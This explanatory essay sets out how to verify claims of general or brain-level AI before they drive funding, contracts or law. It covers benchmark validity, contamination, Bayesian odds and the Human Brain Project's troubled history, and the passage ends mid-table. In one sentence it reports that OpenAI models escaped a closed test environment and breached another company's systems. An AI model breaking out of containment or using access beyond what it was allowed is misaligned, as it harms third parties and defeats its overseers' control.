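# Verifying claims of general or brain-level AI before they drive policy

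## What is being claimed, and who acts on it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In brain simulation, researchers copy the cells and wiring of an animal's brain into software and run the copy. In both fields, companies, scientists and officials have announced successes or said they were coming soon, and other people have spent money, signed contracts or drafted laws based on these announcements. Verification means finding out whether an announcement is true before making such decisions.

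Claims of AGI are hard to interpret because the term has no settled definition. In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines adopted the term. It has since influenced trillions of dollars of investment while its meaning shifted, according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Some older definitions were met several years ago, while others require essential faculties that today's systems still lack.

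### Three kinds of claim

An *arrival claim* is a statement that an existing system has general or brain-level intelligence. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made one on September 3, 2026, when he closed the press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

A *promise claim* is a statement that general or brain-level AI will exist by a given date if someone funds or allows it. In 2009, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years".

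An *equivalence claim* is a statement that a simulation or machine matches a particular brain in size, structure or function. In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM told supercomputing specialists that his group's software had simulated a cat's brain.

Each kind needs a different check. Testers can examine the system behind an arrival claim today if its owner gives them access. Nobody can test a promised machine, so a reviewer has to judge the plan, the intermediate steps and the record of the people making the promise. An equivalence claim is hard to check because "matches" is ambiguous, since a simulation could have as many neurons as a cat and behave nothing like one. Modha's program won the Gordon Bell Prize, but that prize recognises achievement in high-performance computing, so it is little evidence that the program matched a cat's brain. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able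 to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts the public dispute that followed, in which Markram, who had made the ten-year promise, challenged Modha's claim.

One announcement can contain more than one kind of claim. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly and said that a copy of a real fly's brain was driving it, which is an equivalence claim. According to The Decoder, the copy has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, taken from electron microscope images and connected to a simulated body. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is a promise claim. The mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 560 times as many as the fly's.

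Eon's simulation rests on a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Connectomes of flies are real scientific achievements. Google Research has described one for the complete brain of a male fruit fly, while adding that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons remains out of reach. An accurate connectome supports a claim about a brain's structure, but it doesn't show that a simulation built from it works as the animal's brain does. *The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal eLife, describes a biologically unrealistic brain-and-body model that was trained until it, too, produced convincing behaviour. Convincing behaviour in a simulated fly is therefore weak evidence that the simulation works like a fly's brain. A published review of *The digital sphinx* describes the paper's main purpose as dispelling Eon's claims.

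Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that the company had "uploaded" a fly, and the posts drew millions of views before the technical account appeared. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, responded by asking the field to agree on success criteria for specific emulation goals.

### Who decides, and how the claim reaches them

Evaluators decide what a test result supports. Some work in government laboratories or universities, and others work for the companies whose systems they test. Funders, who may be public agencies, investors or corporate partners, decide whether to start or continue funding a project. Regulators decide whether a developer may build or sell a system and on what conditions, within the powers legislators give them. Funders and regulators seldom run tests themselves. They act on what evaluators tell them or, when nobody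 has evaluated the claim, on the claim itself.

A **grant application** usually contains a promise claim. The applicant describes a future result with a budget and a timetable, outside reviewers score the proposal, and the agency pays over several years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram initially led, got its funding through this kind of competition. There is no finished system to test when the agency awards the money, so its best chance to check the claim comes later, at a *stage gate*, a point at which funding continues only if the project has reached a result named in advance.

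A **contract clause** can make payments depend on a claim that AGI has arrived. The best-known case is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate backer. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) published that month, an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

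The arrangement lasted six months. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention the panel. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and noted that as late as February the two companies had described the definition and the process as unchanged. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger behind it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In March, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, and the revenue share would have depended on the answer. By September, a declaration would not have affected payments between the two companies,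 which is a reason to read it as a looser kind of statement.

A **product launch** puts an arrival claim in front of customers and regulators at once, and in 2026 a developer needed nobody's agreement to make one. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. However, that review is voluntary, and its framework expressly disclaims any power to clear a model for release, while the European Commission can begin its own evaluations only once a model is on the market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI did delay Astra's release for more safety testing, but because of a specific, testable ability rather than the label "AGI". It had determined that the model could reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected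 computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

A bill can turn any of these claims into a legal question. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced development until the department has issued safety rules, and require federal approval before public deployment. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases, but the bill is unlikely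 to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If it did pass, an official would have to rule on whether a given machine exceeds human cognition, and a company that gains customers by announcing human-level intelligence would have strong reasons to deny that its system goes beyond it.

The U.S. Congress has already legislated about AGI once. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee that will write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027. The section's list of definitions does not include AGI, so the committee will have to decide for itself what counts as AGI.

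### The basic terms of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The widely used GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one. What a score means depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A high score on GSM8K is decent evidence of skill at school arithmetic, much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, and weaker still of intelligence.

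Benchmark authors often leave that gap open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review may miss benchmarks that companies develop and release without peer review, an important limitation because companies' own tests feature heavily at product launches.

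*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling answers that it seems to have reasoned out. Public benchmarks circulate on the internet, and developers train on enormous quantities of text from it. Bean and colleagues expect some contamination even from developers acting in good faith. When researchers gave models fresh questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination from the original set.

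The usual remedy is a *held-out test set*, items that testers keep from developers so that no system can have trained on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scheduled a voluntary programme on this principle to start in summer 2026. Developers submit a model, and NIST runs it on held-out data and publishes the score. The first tasks cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video. Keeping the data secret does not make the score apply more broadly, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

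An AI agent, meaning a model that takes many steps with tools to finish a job, needs a *harness*. This is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between requests and how its context (the text it has in view at each step) is managed. The same model can get quite different results in different harnesses. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Six leading models tested in the first harness differed by only 4.9 points from best to worst, about half the difference that changing the harness made to Claude Opus 4.5. Their argument covers long tasks and models of similar strength, and a large enough difference between models would still show in the scores.

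To find out which part of a system produced the score, researchers use *ablation*, which means removing one part, running the test again and measuring how much performance falls. Zhang and colleagues cite the reverse comparison, in which adding a single search tool to an otherwise identical setup raised several models' scores by about two points. Ablation also works for brain simulations. If an experimenter scrambled the wiring in a simulated fly and the fly still walked, the connectome could not be contributing much to the walking.

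An outsider can check a result by rerunning the analysis with the original data and code, or by repeating the experiment with new data to answer the same question. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls the first "reproducibility" and the second "replicability". Rerunning catches bugs and calculation errors. It will not catch contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well the second time, but repeating the experiment with fresh questions might expose the problem. Both are difficult when the model, the data or the harness is a trade secret. Standards are also new; in early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

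### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and fill out a draft tax return, and that it helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. A reviewer who rejects a claim of great capability on sight is therefore relying on an out-of-date picture. The harder questions concern generality, reliability, autonomy and timing. Strength in code and mathematics may not carry over to the rest of what people do with their minds. A system that can do a task may still fail at it one time in ten, or may not work for long before a person has to step in. And the claimed ability may exist now, in a system that outsiders can test, or may be something the developer expects next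 year. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI in the 1990s, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That is one expert's impression of one model, but it shows how a person can accept a system's capability and still doubt that it is AGI.

### Two ways to be wrong

A funder who acts on a false claim spends money for years on a machine that never appears, and other projects go unfunded. Under a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, a regulator who wrongly concluded that a system exceeded human cognition could outlaw a useful product and expose its makers to prosecution.

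The other error is to ignore a true claim. A funder then passes over work that would have succeeded, or a regulator leaves in place safeguards designed for weaker systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small-scale example of what can happen when safeguards are too weak. Its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Avoiding one error makes the other more likely. An agency that refused to pay for a simulated mouse brain until it saw one work would never lose money on a false promise, but it would also miss every chance to fund a project that could deliver one.

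## How much evidence does an extraordinary claim need?

A reviewer who wants to avoid both errors has to decide how much evidence to ask for. Scientists often cite the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in the late 1970s. The maxim doesn't specify an amount, but it can be stated exactly using Bayes' rule, a rule of probability more than two centuries old. A reviewer can use the rule to calculate how far a particular test result should shift the odds that a claim is true.

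### From miracles to flying saucers

The maxim comes from arguments about miracles. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, lists dated wordings going back to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "require a very extraordinary proof". Forty years later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the reasoning in *Of Miracles*. He argued that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something that hardly ever happens, our experience of witnesses gives us reason to believe the report, but our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it. Hume advised asking which would be the greater miracle, that the event happened or that the testimony was false, and rejecting that one.

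Hume knew that judging reports by past experience could mislead a careful person. He cited an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled freezing, but the prince was wrong because all his experience came from a warm climate.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace quantified this idea in the early nineteenth century. In his example, a witness tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws a ball from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls, and the witness reports number 79. The chance of drawing 79 was 1 in 1,000, yet the report is 90% likely to be true, because a lying witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would seldom have chosen 79. In a second case, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness reports white. Drawing white is as improbable as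 drawing 79, but any lie about a black ball must now be a report of white, so the probability that the ball was white is under 1%.

So whether a claim is believable depends as much on how easily the same report could arise if the claim were false as on how improbable the claim is. Laplace also considered a witness who stands to gain from naming number 79. If one in nine of that witness's lies would name 79, the probability that the report is true falls from 90% to about 8%. A company that profits from announcing human-level AI is in much the same position.

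The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1975 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary "proof", and Sagan was using the familiar wording by 1977. Sagan applied it to levitation, alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids, but he never defined "extraordinary". He still thought scientists should be willing to examine such claims. Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan organised scientific conferences on UFOs and thought opposition to novelty was as much of a problem as public gullibility.

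### The rule in exact form

*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes Sagan's maxim as essentially a paraphrase of Bayes' theorem. The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

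The first term on the right is the *prior odds*, the odds on the claim before the evidence. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after taking the evidence into account.

An extraordinary claim has very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Physicists already reason this way, at least informally. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) gives the example of an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that seemed to show protons colliding without conserving energy. Physicists would need extremely strong data to accept this result, because they have such good reason to think energy is always conserved.

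If a claim has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, and a system is ten times likelier to pass a test if the claim is true than if it is false, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or a probability of about 9%. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) cites a common scale on which a ratio of ten counts as "strong evidence", but the claim is still probably false. Passing a second, independent test of equal strength raises the odds to 100:99, or about 50%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how harmful it would be to act on a false claim or ignore a true one.

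Suppose developers make 1,000 claims of general or brain-level AI and 10 are true. Every system with the claimed ability passes the test, as does one in ten of those without it.

| Stage | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a remaining claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| After a second, independent test | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
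| After a second test with the same leaked answers | 10 | about 82 | 11% |

The last row shows how contamination can affect the result. Suppose 80 of the 99 systems that wrongly passed did so because the answers were in their training data, and the second test draws on the same leaked questions. Those 80 will pass again, and about two of the other 19 will pass by luck. The second test's likelihood ratio is now about 1.2 instead of 10, even though the test looks as demanding as the first. Further tests from the same source would eliminate the last lucky systems but not the 80, so the probability would stay at about 11% however many tests the developer reported. A single test on held-out questions would eliminate most of the 80.

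### When evidence repeats itself

Strictly, then, before multiplying likelihood ratios a reviewer must ask how probable the second result was given the first. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* discusses a calculation that skipped this step, in the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse whom prosecutors accused of murdering patients. A commentator named De Vos began with a probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000, gave each incriminating fact its own likelihood ratio, and multiplied them as if the facts were independent. This gave odds of roughly 8.75 to 1 that de Berk was guilty, or a probability of about 90%, but a court acquitted her in 2010.

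Even a small chance that all the evidence shares a flaw limits how sure anyone can be of a claim. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) modelled police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model then added a 1% chance that the whole line-up was biased, so that nine witnesses in ten would pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses could then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even when only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three, because such perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up. The result depends on the bias affecting every witness alike, and leaked test answers affect benchmark results in the same way. A perfect record across a dozen public benchmarks should therefore make a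 reviewer a little more suspicious of the benchmarks.

Agreement among reviewers can also be weak evidence when they all rely on the same source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, a 2026 paper, describes groups of AI agents that all read the same feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answer. Similarly, ten news stories about one press briefing provide little more evidence than one story.

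### What is wrong with the word "extraordinary"

Deming mainly objects that critics can call any claim extraordinary if it goes against majority opinion, and so use the maxim to "suppress innovation and maintain orthodoxy". In one of his examples, researchers proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid hit North America 12,900 years ago and caused sudden cooling. They pointed to sediment layers from that time containing glass spherules and unusual amounts of iridium. Two critics replied that this extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence. Calling the claim extraordinary did not establish how unlikely an impact was, or how much more likely the iridium would be if one had occurred.

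Another objection is that startling claims sometimes need only everyday evidence. McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the absurd-sounding example that every minute you breathe in a few molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. A textbook and some arithmetic are enough to support it. One breath contains roughly as many molecules as there are breaths of air in the atmosphere, so once Caesar's last breath had mixed evenly, each later breath would contain about one of its molecules. The exact rule allows for this, because a likelihood ratio measures how well evidence separates true claims from false ones, and sound arithmetic from well-established facts does that very well without being exotic or expensive.

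Deming's complaint about the word "extraordinary" is fair, and the best reply is to replace the word with a number. A reviewer who thinks a claim improbable should say how improbable, which earlier cases that estimate is based on, and what result would change their mind. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* makes a similar point, that a strong prior is justified when a large amount of earlier data supports it. Others can then challenge the number, though they may still disagree. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a guide to statistics in suspected medical murders, accepts that prior odds can reasonably differ from one judge to another. Two independent tests of strength ten would take a reviewer who began at 1 in 20 to 84%, but one who began at 1 in 1,000 to only 9%. If neither had published a starting figure, their disagreement would seem to be about the tests rather than their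 priors.

Deming's own remedy works less well. He would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of observations directly contradicts, and he takes extraordinary evidence to mean a larger number of observations supporting the claim. If people have watched lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to outweigh them. This measures evidence only by the number of observations, and the line-ups show why that fails.

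### Choosing a prior

Deming's aeroplane example is stronger. Before anyone had flown, a sceptic could have cited millions of falling stones as evidence that heavy objects cannot stay in the air. But "a stone is not an airplane", Deming writes, because stones have no engines or wings. In modern terms, the sceptic chose the wrong *reference class*, the set of earlier cases used to judge a new one. The Indian prince made the same mistake about the weather.

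Deming also requires the earlier cases to be identical in every respect. If a single detail of a cold fusion experiment has changed, he argues, the earlier failures no longer count, and one success makes the record one to zero in favour. This goes too far, because every new machine differs from the last in some detail, and its maker could always erase a record of failure by changing a part. A reviewer has to ask whether the difference could plausibly change the result, as wings do.

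*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) shows that after *n* cases without an event, the probability that the next case will produce it is about 1/(*n* + 2). This gives a starting probability for a new claim when all earlier claims of the same kind have failed. After 98 failures, it would be 1 in 100. The probability falls with each failure but never reaches zero, which matters because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

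A recent claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis shows how to use a reference class. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) begins by noting that people claim proofs every year and almost all are wrong. It then notes that this claim differed because Alpöge is a serious number theorist and had released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

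The second difference was decisive. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code ran to 17 million lines, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. The prior was tiny, but a false proof has almost no chance of passing such a check, so the likelihood ratio was enormous. Experts still had to examine exactly what the Lean theorem stated, as Yates (2026) noted on the first day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless, just as a high score means little on a benchmark with poor construct validity.

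Most claims about AI have no obvious reference class. "Announcements of human-level intelligence" and "companies' reports of what a new model can do on named tasks" would give very different priors for the same press release. Reviewers should try several classes and publish the range of priors. They can also work backwards from the evidence that would convince them. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012) describes this method, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose a reviewer would need a system to pass three independent tests to reach even odds, and each pass is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That reviewer has an implicit prior of about 1 in 1,000. A reviewer whom no number of passes would convince probably suspects that the tests share a flaw, and should say what it is.

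### Splitting a claim into parts

"AGI has arrived" is hard to place in any class because it combines four claims: the system can do certain difficult tasks as well as a skilled person (*capability*), it can do so across most mental work (*breadth*), it can do so without much help (*autonomy*), and all of this is true now (*date*).

The whole claim is true only if every part is true. Its probability is therefore the product of the parts' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier parts are true. Four parts at 80% each give only 41%. Strong evidence for one part may still leave the whole claim unlikely. Suppose a reviewer puts capability at 50%, breadth at 40%, autonomy at 50% and the date at 50%, which gives the whole claim a probability of 5%. If new results raise capability to 95%, the whole claim rises only to 9.5%.

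AI progress since 2025 has had this lopsided effect, raising the odds on capability most, above all in mathematics and software. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why this proof counts for more than earlier ones. He argues that a sceptic could ask whether the earlier proofs solved famous problems that happened to suit AI, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A reviewer who still starts at 1 in 100 when a developer reports research-level mathematics is in the position of the Indian prince.

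The case for raising the odds on breadth is weaker. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". That would include a great deal of engineering, but much human work, such as judging a grant proposal or running a school, has no automatic check like Lean. Scores have risen fast on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, which is some evidence that models are also getting better outside mathematics and code. Models now finish day-long software jobs, which justifies raising the odds on autonomy in software. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge described it as joint work and it is hard to know how far Claude would have got without a number theorist.

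Yudkowsky noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. That nine-year miss is a reason to allow for earlier dates, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check, and to distrust any precise date, including a company's own. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* distinguishes between arguing that people's prior for a claim is too low and arguing that the claim is almost certainly true. Someone can think that reviewers have underrated the chance of AGI by 2030 and still doubt that any company has built it.

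Progress in language models does very little to make claims about brain simulation more credible. A model's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that a copy of a fly's connectome works as the fly's brain does, and Markram's 2009 promise of a simulated brain within ten years is still unfulfilled. Earlier attempts to simulate brains are the right reference class for the next such promise.

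## What happened when Europe funded a promise to simulate the human brain?

The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was one of the largest research projects the European Union has ever funded. It grew out of Markram's promise, in a 2009 TED talk, that within ten years a supercomputer could simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). He said he would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* (October 2015) lists other benefits he predicted, including faster drug discovery, fewer animal experiments, a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease, and robots that might be intelligent.

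Markram had a strong record as an experimenter. In 1994 he became the first scientist to attach recording pipettes to two living neurons at once, which let him measure the signals between them. From 2005 he led the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to simulate a small piece of rat brain. But when he proposed scaling the work up to a whole human brain, he had not yet published a comprehensive, peer-reviewed account of Blue Brain's results, so reviewers had little evidence that he could do it.

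### A promise that suited its funder

In 2009, while Markram was looking for money, the digital technology department of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, began designing a contest for "flagship" projects, each worth at least €1 billion over ten years. Officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing, and they wanted the winners to help European industry catch up. Six proposals reached the final. In January 2013 the Human Brain Project won, along with the Graphene Flagship, a consortium that develops industrial uses for the nanomaterial graphene.

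A jury of 25 experts made the choice, at least one of them a neuroscientist and the rest from other fields. The Commission withheld their names even after the decision, telling Scientific American that this was necessary to avoid "repercussions on the personal and professional life" of the experts. Anonymity can protect reviewers from lobbying and revenge, but here it also prevented outsiders from seeing how few jurors could judge the proposal's central claim. A materials scientist or a software engineer can compare budgets and management plans, but only a neuroscientist can judge whether a cell-by-cell simulation of the brain is feasible and what anyone would learn from it.

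In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, the neuroscientist Frégnac (2023), who took part in the project's early phase, recalls that most participants thought from the start that a fully digitised human brain was unlikely within ten years. Frégnac adds that most probably didn't think they had to deliver it, because the contest invited "blue-sky" ideas at the limits of feasibility. This is one participant's memory a decade later, but others said similar things at the time. Eilon Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Scientific American in 2015, "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done." A funder could have learned of these doubts by asking the applicants' colleagues in confidence.

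The contest also rewarded exaggeration. Christoph Ebell, the project's executive director by 2015, described meetings at which someone says that the text has to be more exciting: "Then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists." In such a contest, a bold promise has a likelihood ratio close to one, because applicants will promise a brain in ten years whether or not their plans are workable. The jury therefore learns almost nothing from the promise about whether a plan is workable.

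The project may have needed a bold promise to win funding. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubted that it would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". He is quoted in *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 Scientific American article that first appeared in Nature. If he is right, a more honest application proposing the same science would have been rejected.

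After the award, the project's leaders faced few checks from inside either. A mediation committee found in 2015 that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which divided the money among 112 institutions, and that some of it went to board members' own projects. Markram also belonged to every advisory board while reporting to all of them. If an adviser had doubted the simulation's progress, Markram would have been both a fellow adviser and the person answering to the board. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* quotes a further finding that he appointed members of the management team. His university, EPFL in Lausanne, coordinated the whole project while also running Blue Brain. Frégnac regards this as another possible conflict of interest, though he notes that no other institution with similar experience had volunteered.

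### The open letter

The crisis began with a vote in Paris in March 2014, five months after the project started. Its three directors, Markram, Karlheinz Meier and Richard Frackowiak, wanted to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making, from the core programme. Destexhe, a founding member who hosted the meeting, recalls in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that the directors forced the decision through although nearly half of the project opposed it. He still calls their reasons obscure. Markram has described the dispute as one over funding. A network of 18 laboratories left the project.

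In July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which over 800 eventually signed. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). The scientists objected to the project's "narrow" approach, accused it of "substantial failures" of openness and governance, and threatened to boycott it if the Commission did not act.

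Markram replied that the critics were a minority and that the charge of secrecy was "entirely groundless", as Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported. Other members complained that the protest "divides rather than unifies our efforts to understand the brain", according to BioWorld's *Computer science vs biology at heart of Human Brain Project row*. The project, then less than a year old, also answered that simulating the brain was a target and that the main benefits would come from the technology built on the way there, a much safer claim than the one in the TED talk.

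The dispute was partly scientific. Many neuroscientists thought that even a perfect copy of the brain's cells would explain little about thought, just as an atom-by-atom copy of a computer would explain little about its software. Destexhe replies that physicists explain large things from small ones, such as turbulence from the interactions of molecules, and that modellers have explained decision-making and some illusions by connecting simple model neurons. This is a good defence of building models up from parts, but a weaker defence of Markram's plan, because the brain models he cites used simplified neurons and Markram wanted to reproduce real ones in detail.

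### What the mediators found

The project's board set up a mediation process in September 2014. Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. The committee published a 53-page report in March 2015, and all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point.

The committee concluded that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result. It recommended bringing back cognitive neuroscience, because removing it would make it harder to integrate and validate different approaches to simulating the brain. Anyone trying to verify a simulated brain would need to compare it with what a working brain does, and the directors had cut the researchers who study this.

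The committee's main recommendation was that the project "define a unique set of concrete and achievable long-term objectives", as quoted in Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain*. It also asked for fewer priorities, several complementary models at different scales instead of a single grand one, and open competitions for outside researchers. Its last scientific recommendation was that the project communicate its mission "clearly and faithfully".

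The project's board supported the original vision more than the committee did. Most board members felt that the recommendations would turn a "visionary project into an average one", and they described brain simulation as the project's "unique selling point", according to an editorial that Midtown Blogger (2015) reposted. The board was right that the new aims were less exciting, but the committee had just found that the excitement that won the contest had also misled people.

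Days before the mediators published, the Commission released a review by its own panel, whose members' names it shared only with the project. This panel also required changes, but was much less explicit about governance failures. Grant summed up the message as reform or die in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. In slides prepared for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) described what was apparently the same review as positive and said it had found that the project had fulfilled many of its expected goals. A politician who saw only the slides would have had little idea how much trouble the project was in.

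The reforms went ahead. The board had already voted on February 26, 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, removing the directors from their positions, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member board replaced the committee. Every group in the consortium, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the project. Scientific leadership later moved from EPFL to Jülich, the home institution of the mediation committee's chair. That doesn't discredit the committee's findings, but a chair from an institution outside the project would have avoided any question of a conflict of interest.

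### How the aim changed

The project's aim had begun to change before any of this. According to Frégnac, the contract EPFL signed with the Commission was already quite different from the winning proposal, with more emphasis on databases and supercomputing and less on brain science. The mediation accelerated the change. When the Commission signed a new agreement in the autumn of 2015, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *European Commission signs agreement to take Human Brain Project into next phase* (2015) described the project as a provider of infrastructure, software tools and mathematical models.

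Under the new leaders, researchers paid less attention to individual cells. They worked more with brain imaging and with *population models*, in which one set of equations stands for the average activity of all the neurons in a small region. Some of these models cover the whole brain and run on a laptop. They simulate the human brain in a looser sense than the TED talk described, because they don't give each of the 86 billion neurons its own counterpart. By 2023 the project's scientists were calling a full replica of the brain "neither achievable" nor of clear practical use, in a position paper that Frégnac quotes. They proposed "digital twins" instead, meaning models of one person's brain built for a particular purpose such as planning surgery.

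The table sets out the stated aims, with the result that would have shown each one to have failed.

| Where the aim appears | What it was | What would have counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Markram's talk, 2009 | A simulated human brain within ten years | No such simulation by 2019 |
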